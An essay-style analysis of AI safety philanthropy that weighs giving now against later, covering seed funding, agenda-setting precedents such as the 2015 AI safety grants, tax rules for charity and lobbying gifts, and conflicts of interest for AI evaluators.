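Money can still persuade a few more people to start organizations, especially if it reduces the risk of leaving a job. A donor could promise a second year of funding if the founder meets agreed milestones, or pay a strong candidate for three months to work out a plan. Either way, the donor is looking for founders instead of waiting for them to apply. If nobody suitable accepts, the donor should keep the money.

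Large donors may also start organizations themselves. Apollo is weak evidence for the importance of small donors, because Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for most of its launch. Manifund raised only about a sixth of the combined total in those months, and Apollo might well have started without that money, though with fewer staff. A small donor has a stronger claim to credit when large funders have already refused for reasons that do not apply to that donor. For example, a foundation may avoid a project because it fears bad publicity, which matters less to a private individual. If it refused because it doubted the founder's honesty, that should concern any donor.

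New foundations will be slower to recruit founders than established ones because they have to hire staff first. Early donors' choices therefore matter most for perhaps a year or two. After that, seed funding may be as easy to get as any other kind.

Plentiful money also attracts people who want it for the wrong reasons. Feeding Our Future, a Minnesota nonprofit that sponsored meal sites for children, paid out about $3.4 million in federal funds in 2019 and nearly $200 million in 2021, after the government relaxed its checks during the pandemic. Prosecutors later showed that many of the sites had claimed money for meals they never served. AI safety grants work differently, but a hurried funder can also treat rapid growth as proof of success. Weak projects are more common than fraud and harder to spot, because a mediocre report on AI risk can look much like a good one.

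Donors can limit both risks by paying in stages. With the same $3 million, a donor could give 20 teams $50,000 each for a three-month trial and then give the best five $400,000 each. Good teams would lose little time if the donor decided quickly, because they would spend the trial on work they had already planned.

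## Does early funding set the agenda for what comes after?

Early donors choose which ideas get funded and which organizations survive their first years. A common argument for giving early is that these choices still matter after the grants are spent. The first funders influence which problems researchers study, which terms they use and who counts as an expert. Later donors then rely on those experts and mostly fund more of the same kind of work. If that is right, a few million dollars given now could influence how billions are spent later.

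Early funding could set the later agenda through people, documents or attention. Researchers trained in one approach later judge grant applications and hire staff, and they may favor work they understand. Officials and teachers reuse existing definitions, textbooks and precedents because writing new ones takes effort. Attention also becomes harder to get when more groups compete for it, as happens in lobbying.

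An early grant may precede an idea's success without causing it, because good funders pick ideas that were about to succeed anyway. To show influence, researchers need to compare people who got the money or heard the idea with similar people who did not. If they can't, they need a paper trail, such as a distinctive proposal that officials copied from one document into another.

### Economics lessons for judges

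The best measurements come from law and economics, a field that analyzes legal rules by their costs, benefits and incentives. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne began running two-week economics courses for US federal judges. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the funding, and judges stayed at a beachside hotel for free. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) measured how the course changed judges' decisions by comparing judges who attended in different years. Judges who never attended were a poor comparison group because their decisions were already following different trends. Places went to whoever applied first, and the course was oversubscribed from its second year until the late 1980s, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. Courts also assign cases roughly at random, so if a judge's decisions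 changed relative to those of colleagues on the same court, a different mix of cases was probably not the reason.

| Outcome | Change after attending |
|---|---|
| Economics language in appeals court opinions | Up 0.3 standard deviations (about 0.5 before 1987) |
| Votes against federal labor and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points |
| Share of convicted defendants sent to prison | Up 6 percentage points |
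| Length of prison sentences | Up about 20% |

These are large effects for two weeks of teaching. They appeared even in criminal sentencing, which the course did not emphasize. Ash and colleagues also estimated the effect on the courts as a whole. By their most cautious estimate, attending made a judge 5 percentage points more likely to cast a conservative vote in economic cases. Since 40% of appeals judges attended, the course would explain 2 points of a 20-point rise in conservative voting between the mid-1970s and early 2000s.

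The result for agency votes is less secure than it looks, because in most versions of the analysis judges' votes had begun to shift in the three years before they attended the course. Some judges may have signed up because their views were already changing. The study design also captures only the first few years after the course.

The language results partly support the idea that donors have to spend more to get attention later. The course changed judges' writing most before 1987, when its ideas were still new to them. The difference in language later faded, probably in part because other judges were learning the same ideas elsewhere. To that extent, the donors paid for some judges to learn the ideas sooner than they otherwise would have.

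They also had plenty of time. If the effect of training a judge had fallen by two-thirds over ten years while the cost stayed the same, a donor would have needed a return of only about 12% a year to make waiting worthwhile. Funding AI policy early is more urgent than that only if views are settling much faster.

Precedent may have carried the effect further. Judges who had taken the course wrote 28,720 lead opinions in the appeals courts between 1976 and 2005, and later appeals cases cited them more than 300,000 times. But many of those opinions would have come out the same way without the course. There is less evidence that the ideas spread from judge to judge. In a 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues reported that judges used more economics language after working with trained colleagues, but in the later version they found little sign of this.

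### Where the later money went

Luke Muehlhauser examined whether later donors followed the first ones by reading histories of young fields that donors had tried to grow, in work for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The link is well documented in the field of law and economics. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes how the John M. Olin Foundation learned about the subject from Manne and then became its largest funder for decades. From the early 1980s, the foundation paid for programs at elite law schools, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools wanted them too.

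People trained with early money also became the next generation of teachers. One of Manne's programs paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows got academic jobs, mostly in law schools. Competition was light at first. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered articles of his going from idea to acceptance by a major law review within four days.

Other fields may not be able to repeat this. Muehlhauser thinks free-market ideas spread largely because they benefited businesses and wealthy people, who could afford to promote them. Strict AI safety rules would impose costs on AI companies, though many of the likely donors own shares in those companies and say they want such rules.

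Overall, Muehlhauser found that the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. The evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests, because he chose the cases partly for having good written histories, and successful fields are more likely to have those. He planned to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, which includes law and economics.

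### The first AI safety grants

AI safety had an early funding round of its own in 2015. That January, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk promised it $10 million for research. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists the 37 projects it chose from nearly 300 applications. The institute's later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page gives the total for this first round as $6.5 million. Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants in 2025 came to about 60 times that amount.

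The table shows what became of five recipients.

| Recipient | Project in 2015 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, University of Oxford | A center for AI strategy ($1.5 million, the largest grant) | Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024, but GovAI, which began there, continues |
| Paul Christiano | AI that acts as a human overseer would have chosen | Helped develop training from human feedback, now standard for chatbots |
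| Long Ouyang | Software that works out what a user means | Lead author of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions |
| Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Mathematical foundations for keeping AI aligned with human interests | The institute turned mainly to public communication and policy |
| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | Forecasting AI progress | Ran widely cited surveys of AI researchers |

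Small grants sometimes went to people who later became influential. AI Impacts received $49,310, which together with another small grant was enough to fund one part-time researcher (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). But Christiano was already publishing on how to control AI in 2015, and he and Ouyang did much of the work that made them influential as OpenAI employees. The round may have mostly identified good people rather than changed what they worked on.

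The clearest documented link is to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out five research problems that scientists could study with experiments on existing systems. Its acknowledgments name Christiano's grant. Of his co-authors, Jacob Steinhardt also received funding in that round, and Dario Amodei reviewed applications. The 2016 paper classified accidents by where the technical design process went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still called this classification "commonly cited", but applied it to real cases and argued that such frameworks miss important parts of the problem.

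Some of the 2015 round's judges also chose later recipients. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the round, became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk and investigated its 2018 fellowships, for which it chose seven of more than 180 applicants. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, pushed for 11 proposals to reach the second stage in 2015. Ten did, and four received grants. Open Philanthropy was not confident that the round had affected Amodei's interest in safety.

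The projects funded in 2015 did not fix the field's agenda, and they were a poor guide to what it would become. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains why it added $1,186,000, Open Philanthropy noted that deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among them. Deep learning is the technique behind today's leading AI systems, and most technical safety research now concerns it.

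More money followed the grants, but it is hard to link the two. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced a new center involving Oxford and Cambridge that December. The Leverhulme Trust's grant for the center was larger than the whole first round, but it came only five months after the awards and may already have been in preparation. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) found a better link to the National Science Foundation. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor with a grant from the round, had argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The foundation had contacted Russell partly because of an open letter published before the grants, so the letter may have mattered more than the money.

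By then the grants had led to 43 papers and 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy judged four projects especially likely to help the field grow, and thought the researchers on eight others would probably have done similar work without the grants. It had also become more worried that some academics were relabeling research they already planned to do. Like the training programs, Open Philanthropy published no comparison between the applicants it studied and those who were rejected, who numbered about 260 in this case.

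### *Situational Awareness* and the race with China

People can also try to set an agenda by publishing an essay, which costs much less than a grant program. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and that the government would end up running the effort to build advanced AI. Five months later a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. In July 2025 the Trump administration called its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

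Aschenbrenner was far from the first to describe AI as a race between countries, though advocates of early giving cite his essay as proof that the first person to frame an issue shapes everyone else's response. In 2017 China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A US national security commission urged the country to compete with China in 2021, and the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips in 2022. Officials who spoke of a race in 2025 could have got the idea from any of these.

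Better evidence of influence would be officials adopting the essay's less common ideas, especially its short timeline and its expectation of a government-run project. The case would be strong if they did so soon after reading it and cited it in their drafts or emails. The commission's recommendation fits this pattern, but people had compared AI to the Manhattan Project before the essay. The 2025 plan fits less well because it relied on private companies and light regulation. The essay probably made an existing idea more urgent for people already following AI, but there is little basis for crediting it with the government's general view.

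The example should also worry donors who want to fund new ways of framing AI risk, because an author can't control which part of an argument other people repeat. Aschenbrenner warned at length about losing control of advanced AI, but opponents of regulation now use the race with China as an argument against safety rules.

### When the first agenda is wrong

Bioethics shows how long an early agenda can last. Muehlhauser estimates that its funders spent $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did. Doctors had written no suitable textbooks, so teachers used one from an institute that the Kennedy Foundation had paid to create. Early bioethicists also influenced laws and court rulings. Those laws and rulings still carry unusual weight, even though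 bioethicists now hold more varied views.

This happened partly because American doctors had left the subject alone. In Europe, medical societies kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence. In 2026, companies, governments and universities already have their own AI safety experts and definitions, so an early donor is unlikely to set the field's whole agenda. A donor might still set the agenda for a neglected question, such as how to investigate AI accidents.

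A large later funder can also redirect a field away from its founders' vision. Eric Drexler popularized nanotechnology in the 1980s as the building of tiny machines that would assemble objects atom by atom. When the US government later invested heavily in nanotechnology, it largely excluded Drexler and funded more practical chemistry and materials science. Most of what people now call nanotechnology is not what Drexler described. His machines may have been infeasible. Muehlhauser also suspects that early advocates made enemies by seeking publicity before they had done much technical work and by disparaging chemists.

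Sometimes the original funders correct their own mistakes. In the 1970s, conservative donors paid for regional law firms that mostly reacted to liberal lawsuits and depended on local businesses. In 1980, Michael Horowitz wrote a harsh critique of this approach for the Scaife Foundation. Several foundations cut funding for the old groups, and by the 1990s they had moved it to new ones that won important Supreme Court cases. But the shift took about a decade, which is too long for a donor who expects the decisive period in AI to come within five years.

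Even if an early agenda is correct, it matters who chose it. Three people first drafted the research priorities behind the 2015 grants, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of them worked. More than 5,000 people then signed the accompanying letter, which is evidence of wide support but doesn't show that the signatories had much say in the priorities. The funders and applicants also knew one another well. Open Philanthropy disclosed that the director of one applicant organization shared a house with two analysts at GiveWell, then Open Philanthropy's parent organization. Such ties are common in a small field, but they make it easier for a few friends to mistake their own views for a consensus.

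Later donors would have no better mandate to make these choices, since the public did not choose them either. Early donors can reduce the problem by funding groups that disagree and publishing the reasons for their grants. They could also commission a critique as blunt as Horowitz's from someone who doesn't depend on any of the main funders, and have it ready before the first large employee gifts arrive.

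## What will the new donors leave unfunded?

An early donor who skips a project because it can wait is assuming that someone else will fund it later. That assumption is safe for technical research at well-known nonprofits. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Another $100,000 would change little at either, and Anthropic's employees will probably want to fund similar work.

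Other projects can't count on later donors, either because the law limits where those donors' money can go or because the projects would have to refuse it. These projects need a different kind of donor now and will still need one in 2030.

### Which promised shares can pay for lobbying

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The promised shares are worth about $248 billion at the offering price, but more than half of that can't support a lobbying group. Anthropic's rules bar the Public Benefit Fund from giving any of its $70 billion to lobbying groups, in the US or abroad. The employees' pledged shares and the company match, worth another $66 billion, are for 501(c)(3) charities.

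The other $112 billion belongs to the seven co-founders. They could legally give some of it to a 501(c)(4), but opponents would say that Anthropic was paying for the lobbying. Employees can do what they like with shares they have not pledged, and those shares will probably supply much of the new political money.

The donation match gives employees a strong reason to choose charities. It is reportedly three for one on up to half of the equity of staff who joined before 2025, and one for one on up to a quarter for later hires.

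### What a 501(c)(4) gift has to achieve

Suppose someone in the top federal tax bracket gives $1 million in cash to a 501(c)(3). Since 2026, the law has limited the tax saving to 35% of the deduction, so the gift costs the donor about $650,000. The exact cost is slightly higher because only the part of the gift above 0.5% of the donor's income is deductible. For a donor with an income of $5 million, it would be $658,750.

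The donor could give $650,000 to a 501(c)(4) for the same personal cost. That does more good only if each dollar achieves at least 1.54 times as much there as at the charity.

The hurdle is higher for shares that have risen in value. Suppose an employee holds $1 million of stock that cost almost nothing. Selling it would leave about $762,000 after federal capital gains tax. Giving it to a charity instead would save $350,000 in other tax, so the gift would cost the employee about $412,000. Giving shares directly to a 501(c)(4) also avoids the capital gains tax but earns no deduction, so for the same $412,000 the 501(c)(4) would get about $541,000 of stock.

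| Gift to a charity | Charity receives | 501(c)(4) receives for the same personal cost | How much more each 501(c)(4) dollar must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $1 million | $650,000 | 1.5 times |
| Shares that cost almost nothing | $1 million | $541,000 | 1.8 times |
| The same shares with a one-for-one match | $2 million | $541,000 | 3.7 times |
| The same shares with a three-for-one match | $4 million | $541,000 | 7.4 times |
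| Shares the donor can never deduct | $1 million | $1 million | No more |

The last row matters for employees whose stock is worth far more than their income. A donor can deduct gifts of shares to public charities only up to 30% of income each year, and can carry the excess forward for five years. Someone who earns $500,000 a year could therefore deduct at most $900,000 of shares over six years. Above that amount, a gift of unmatched shares costs the donor the same whether it goes to a charity or a 501(c)(4).

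A lobbying group could plausibly clear the 1.5 hurdle. If the new money halves what an extra dollar achieves at charities but mostly bypasses lobbying groups, a dollar for a lobbying group that was equally effective beforehand would do twice as much as a dollar for a charity. Few groups could clear the 7.4 hurdle, so an employee with a generous match should usually use the match for charities and support lobbying with shares it doesn't cover. Donors without a match, including most early donors, have more reason to fund a 501(c)(4).

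A lobbying group is not effective just because it has little funding, though, and an organization's legal form is only a rough guide to what it does. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are both 501(c)(3)s, so they could receive matched shares if employees wanted to support them.

### Gifts that a billionaire can't make

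In the 2025–26 election cycle, one person could give a federal candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A campaign that wanted to raise $1 million from individuals therefore needed at least 143 donors, however rich they were. The Federal Election Commission will publish the 2027–28 limits in early 2027.

Rich donors can fund super PACs instead, but a campaign can spend its own money on staff or travel, and federal law entitles it to cheaper television advertising shortly before an election. So a dollar given to the campaign is usually worth more to the candidate than a dollar spent by a super PAC.

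A person can give to any number of candidates, with no overall limit. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 in 2025, more than their income that year, to Alex Bores, the California state senator Scott Wiener and other political work on AI safety, according to Transformer. Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to four campaigns by March 2026, which equals only about 57 gifts of the $7,000 maximum. The company has 5,300 employees, according to the Associated Press. If a tenth of them gave the maximum to one candidate, that campaign would receive $3.7 million. But only US citizens and permanent residents may contribute, so some of the staff can't.

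Donors can't use later wealth to make up for campaign gifts they didn't make in time. Someone who gives nothing before a primary normally can't give $7,000 for the general election instead. An engineer with $7,000 to spare in 2027 can give as much to a candidate's campaign as a co-founder with $16 billion, because the same contribution limit applies to both.

### Money that watchdogs refuse

An evaluator's findings can drive customers away from an AI company or lead regulators to act against it. If the company's employees fund the evaluator, they could stop giving after a critical report. The evaluator might soften its conclusions to avoid that, perhaps without noticing. Even if it didn't, readers would have less reason to trust a favorable report.

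METR says it cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" would cover a grant that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund. METR has become stricter. In an earlier appeal for money, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said METR was open to gifts from individual employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it was usually stricter in practice.

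Other groups set different limits on funding. Epoch AI accepts funding from AI companies, including Google, and built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. As of March 2026, the research nonprofit FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from AI company staff. Small evaluators may find it hardest to refuse company money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many of them could come to depend financially on the companies whose products they test.

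Now that Anthropic is listed, anyone with a pension may own a little of its stock, so it is harder to say who has a conflict of interest. But the size of the stake still matters. Suppose a critical report cuts Anthropic's share price by 10%. An employee with $20 million of unsold stock loses $2 million. Someone with $500,000 in an index fund that has 2% of its money in Anthropic loses $1,000, which is too small a conflict to worry about. The employee's conflict is as large as it was before the listing.

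Spreading the donations across thousands of employees prevents any single donor from threatening the evaluator's budget, but a critical report would still make all of them poorer at the same time. Selling the shares before donating helps more, provided the donor sells all of them and has left the company. A former employee who still holds $20 million of stock has much the same financial interest as a current one, though METR's published statement mentions only employees.

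The conflict of interest can extend beyond the donor list. The Associated Press reports that Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That removes their personal financial interest, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues more broadly that if AI shares fall, so would funding for examining AI companies. An evaluator can protect itself by selling donated shares immediately and keeping a reserve.

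Refusing donations does not make an evaluator fully independent, either. METR uses a lot of free computing access from the companies it studies, and it needs their permission to examine unreleased models. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes an independence standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI systems. The standard's checklist covers whether evaluators currently work for the company they are evaluating, but not whether they are negotiating a job there. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was negotiating a job with Anthropic at the time. The checklist also omits recent employment, although the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

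These weaknesses are a reason to improve disclosure, but they don't make employee donations any safer. Anthropic wants outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, so an evaluator that relied on Anthropic's staff for money might lose the work. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, so a well-known evaluator can find other funders, but a new one will have more trouble. Donors with no ties to AI companies are especially valuable to such groups, and will still be after the lock-up ends.

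### What Anthropic's employees have supported so far

Some people fear that the new donors will pay for technical research and avoid anything that might slow their employer down. Transformer wrote in March 2026 that it was reasonable to suspect PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would get little of the money. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on Anthropic's safety policy and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, has argued for helping companies reduce risk in ways that "don't slow them down". He also co-founded Coefficient Giving, so the new donors and the field's largest funder know each other well.

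There is little evidence yet of what employees will choose to fund. The best public record is of their campaign donations, and all four campaigns that Transformer counted were for candidates who support AI regulation. Anthropic's employees are willing to pay for some limits on their industry. But Anthropic also supports AI regulation and funds a group that campaigns for it, so these donations don't show that employees would pay for policies their employer opposes.

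Records of charitable gifts would be more useful, but they are mostly private. When a donor-advised fund pays a charity, the charity's accounts may name only the fund's sponsor. Many employees have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which donations do the most good. Nearly 30 registered for one of its conferences in San Francisco in February 2026. The movement also supports global health and animal welfare. The co-founders may have quite different interests. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has said that at least one plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children.

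Employees of AI companies might not support a pause because it would probably reduce the value of their shares. Most may also sincerely consider a pause a bad idea, since people who think advanced AI development should stop are unlikely to take a job doing it. Either way, advocates of a pause would get little money from this group. Former employees who left over safety concerns might be more sympathetic.

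Coefficient Giving, the largest existing funder, is unlikely to fill the gap. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused it of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. TNW reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Funders may have other reasons to refuse, such as doubts about whether public campaigns work. For an early donor who shares those doubts, the lack of other funders is not enough reason to fund a pause campaign.

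### What Coefficient Giving leaves to others

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which declines some grants Coefficient Giving would like to make. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives the example of conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy. By early 2025, Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, as well as work on whether AI systems could have feelings. As a private foundation, it also cannot contribute to political campaigns.

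Who funds a policy group can affect who listens to it. Coefficient Giving says that a right-of-center group benefits from recognizably right-of-center donors, and that a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Anthropic's employees may fill either role no better than Good Ventures does. A Republican donor in Texas who cares about AI safety may help a conservative think tank more than a much richer engineer in San Francisco would, especially while the think tank is seeking the Republican votes needed to override a veto.

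Some groups also want most of their money to come from outside Good Ventures, even though Good Ventures would give them more. If a group limits Good Ventures to half of its budget, each dollar from someone else lets it accept another from Good Ventures. Most new donors could help with this, as long as the group can accept money from AI company staff.

Other gaps exist because nobody has applied to fill them. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists policy work in neglected countries, better written specifications of how AI models should behave, and software to protect AI companies from theft. More money will not fill these gaps until someone is willing to do the work.

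### Outside donors' 2-to-5-times advantage

Coefficient Giving says it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, the least valuable ones it still makes. Even at 2 times, a cash donation to a 501(c)(4) would exceed the 1.5 times needed to match a deductible gift as good as those marginal grants.

The extra money that an outside gift unlocks can explain less of this advantage than it seems to. Suppose a group does *g* times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants, and each outside dollar brings in another from Good Ventures. Together the two dollars do 2*g* of good, but Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something worth 1, so the outside dollar adds only 2*g* − 1. If the group is no better than a marginal grant, that equals 1, and the match adds nothing. The group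 must be 1.5 times as good as a marginal grant to reach the bottom of Coefficient Giving's range and 3 times as good to reach the top.

Coefficient Giving is in a good position to judge, since its staff see both the grants that Good Ventures makes and those it declines. But it has not published its calculation or the list of grants it used, and it made the estimate while asking people who could give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. The figure also describes opportunities that its staff chose for donors, so people who give to an AI safety group without such advice have less reason to expect the same advantage.

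The estimate dates from October 2025. Since then, Coefficient Giving has roughly tripled its annual commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. If its marginal grants have become weaker as a result, the advantage of outside donors may have grown. But at the time of the estimate it was advising just over 20 individual donors on AI safety, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* refers to dozens of outside funders. These donors may already have funded the best opportunities.

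Outside donors can plausibly find some grants that are better than Good Ventures' marginal ones, but that doesn't justify multiplying the value of every outside gift by 2 or 5. A donor can ask Coefficient Giving which grant it has in mind, why Good Ventures declined it, and whether other donors already know about it. An outside donor may have an advantage if Good Ventures declined for political reasons, but changing the donor would not solve the problem if Good Ventures doubted the group's work.

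### Timing and source by kind of work

The table combines these limits with the effects of delay. "Later donors" means mainly people and funds whose wealth comes from AI company shares. The judgments about delay exclude dilution, which affects any work that later donors also support.

| Kind of work | Does delay hurt? | Will later donors pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research at established nonprofits | A little | Very likely |
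| Fellowships and research stipends | Yes, if suitable mentors or researchers would otherwise go unused | Likely |
| Prizes, scholarships and computing funds | Usually little | Likely |
| New organizations that need a track record | Yes, often by a third over a five-year horizon | Likely once they have one, except for watchdogs that refuse the money |
| Established evaluators and watchdogs | Only if they would have to cut staff | Often not, because of conflicts of interest |
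| Candidates' campaigns | Yes, completely after the election | Partly, since each person's gifts are capped |
| 501(c)(4) lobbying | Yes, especially before the 2027 sessions | Partly, mostly from unpledged shares |
| Conservative and non-US policy groups | Yes, where relationships take years to build | Uncertain, since the donor's identity matters |
| Advocacy for a pause | Yes, if the decisive period is close | Unlikely |
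| Projects that nobody has offered to run | Yes, but money alone won't start them | Likely, once a good founder appears |

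## Is it better to invest the money and give it later?

An early donor who finds a good project that nobody else will fund can still invest the money and give a larger sum later. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and his colleague Tom Davidson argued in July 2026 that large donors should do this with most of their money. Their podcast conversation, Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, was informal and covered early-stage research. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI systems take over the work of improving AI, which makes progress much faster.

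### The case for saving

MacAskill and Davidson think a philanthropist who expects AI to transform the economy could plausibly grow their money 10 to 100 times by buying shares that would gain from it, because other investors do not seem to have allowed for a change that large. Tenfold growth is 115% a year over three years, 58% over five and 26% over ten. A new evaluator that loses a third of its useful years by starting a year late has a break-even return of 50%. By that test, a donor should fund it now if tenfold growth takes ten years, but wait if it takes five.

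The next premise is that AI will remove the hiring bottleneck. If AI systems could fully replace human workers, a project could grow from ten researchers to ten thousand as fast as it could rent the chips.

MacAskill and Davidson also reject the idea that donors must spend everything before AI reaches human level. They think most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, when donors could direct AI systems to research biodefense, computer security, the inner workings of AI models, and neglected subjects that need little besides thought, such as population ethics. As thinking becomes cheap, other prices will shift too, and donors who adapt faster than large institutions may find what MacAskill and Davidson call "crazy philanthropic bargains".

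They do not want donors to stop giving altogether. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a reply written for the grant platform Manifund, quotes MacAskill, who thinks investing will often be less valuable than grants that let a donor give more, faster and more effectively when it matters most. One example might be paying a small team now to learn how to run a foundation staffed mostly by AI.

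MacAskill and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably because someone with $50,000 won't run out of opportunities worth funding now, as a billionaire could. MacAskill estimates that those opportunities total perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### How high could returns be?

Michael Dickens, who is giving away money he earned at a technology startup, debated this with a reader called OscarD in the comments on *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) in May 2026. OscarD thought it reasonable to expect returns of 50 to 100% a year, based on the record of hedge funds that bet on AI. Such funds rarely accept anyone who is not very wealthy, which is another reason the case is weaker for small donors. OscarD also offered a rough calculation. If AI, robotics and computer chips grow from about 3% of the world's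 capital today to most of it after an intelligence explosion, an investor in them would earn about 30 times their money over roughly a decade, or about 41% a year.

Dickens usually assumes a 5% return after inflation. He replied that funds with outstanding results tend to fall back to average, and that shares that do very well for three to five years have tended to lag afterwards. Everyone can see how well AI shares have done, so a donor needs a specific reason to think they are still underpriced. OscarD's calculation also has a gap, because an industry can grow by raising new money to build data centers, which increases its total value without making existing shareholders richer.

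Anthropic's shares offer evidence both for and against investing first. Their value roughly quadrupled in the months before the listing, but most people could not buy them then. Someone who bought when trading opened had lost 21% within days. Tenfold growth from the listing would make Anthropic worth $15 trillion, and hundredfold growth would make it worth $150 trillion. The larger figure is more than the world economy produces in a year, and Anthropic could hardly reach it unless AI had already changed the world enormously.

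Donors who wait will earn the highest returns if AI advances fastest, but they will then have the least time to use the gains. The table gives an example in which fast and slow progress are equally likely.

| AI progress | Growth of the investment | Good done by a dollar later, compared with now | Good done by waiting, per dollar saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 times | 5% | 0.50 |
| Slow | 1.05 times | 90% | 0.95 |
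| Average | 5.5 times | 47.5% | 0.72 |

On these numbers, a dollar invested and given later is expected to do 0.72 times as much good as a dollar given now, so giving now is better. Multiplying the average growth by the average value gives 2.6, which wrongly favors waiting. Waiting would be better if a dollar instead kept more than about 11% of its value when progress is fast. If MacAskill and Davidson are right that money is especially useful during an intelligence explosion, AI shares are an ideal way to save, since they pay most when the donor can use the money best.

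### When later donors own the same shares

According to Carol N, a draft by MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the share should be 30 to 50%. For a donor with a $1 billion budget, that means giving $300 million to $500 million instead of $50 million over about three and a half years. Manifund has an interest in the answer, because it distributes donors' money and suggests its own regranting program as one place to send $100 million. Still, both estimates leave at least half of the budget for 2030 or later, so the two sides agree more than the tone of Manifund's reply suggests.

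Manifund's main argument is that later donors already hold AI shares, so if those shares soar, everyone else's giving will grow along with an early donor's investments. Carol N imagines someone who could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others expect to give will have grown to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of the total.

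This example exaggerates the drop. It compares $100 billion for all causes with a total of $2 billion, which is close to what AI safety alone receives. The $100 billion is also well above the roughly $40 billion a year that Ransohoff and Berger expected. The table uses only AI safety figures. An early donor has $100 million, and other existing donors give $1.8 billion a year. Everyone's wealth then grows tenfold before the early donor gives.

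| New donors' yearly giving to AI safety, at today's share prices | Early donor's share if giving now | Share if waiting | Good done by waiting, if each doubling of total funding does equal good | Good done by waiting, if good grows with the square root of total funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 5.3% | 4.5% | 0.86 times | 2.9 times |
| $2 billion | 5.3% | 2.6% | 0.48 times | 2.2 times |
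| $20 billion | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.08 times | 0.9 times |

The tenfold growth does not affect the early donor's share, because it multiplies every amount in the table. The share falls only because new people start giving. Manifund is therefore right that high returns on AI stock do not protect an early donor from dilution. A donor who kept the money in an ordinary index fund would do far worse. If the fund grew 10% while AI wealth grew tenfold, the donor's share in the middle row would fall to about 0.3%.

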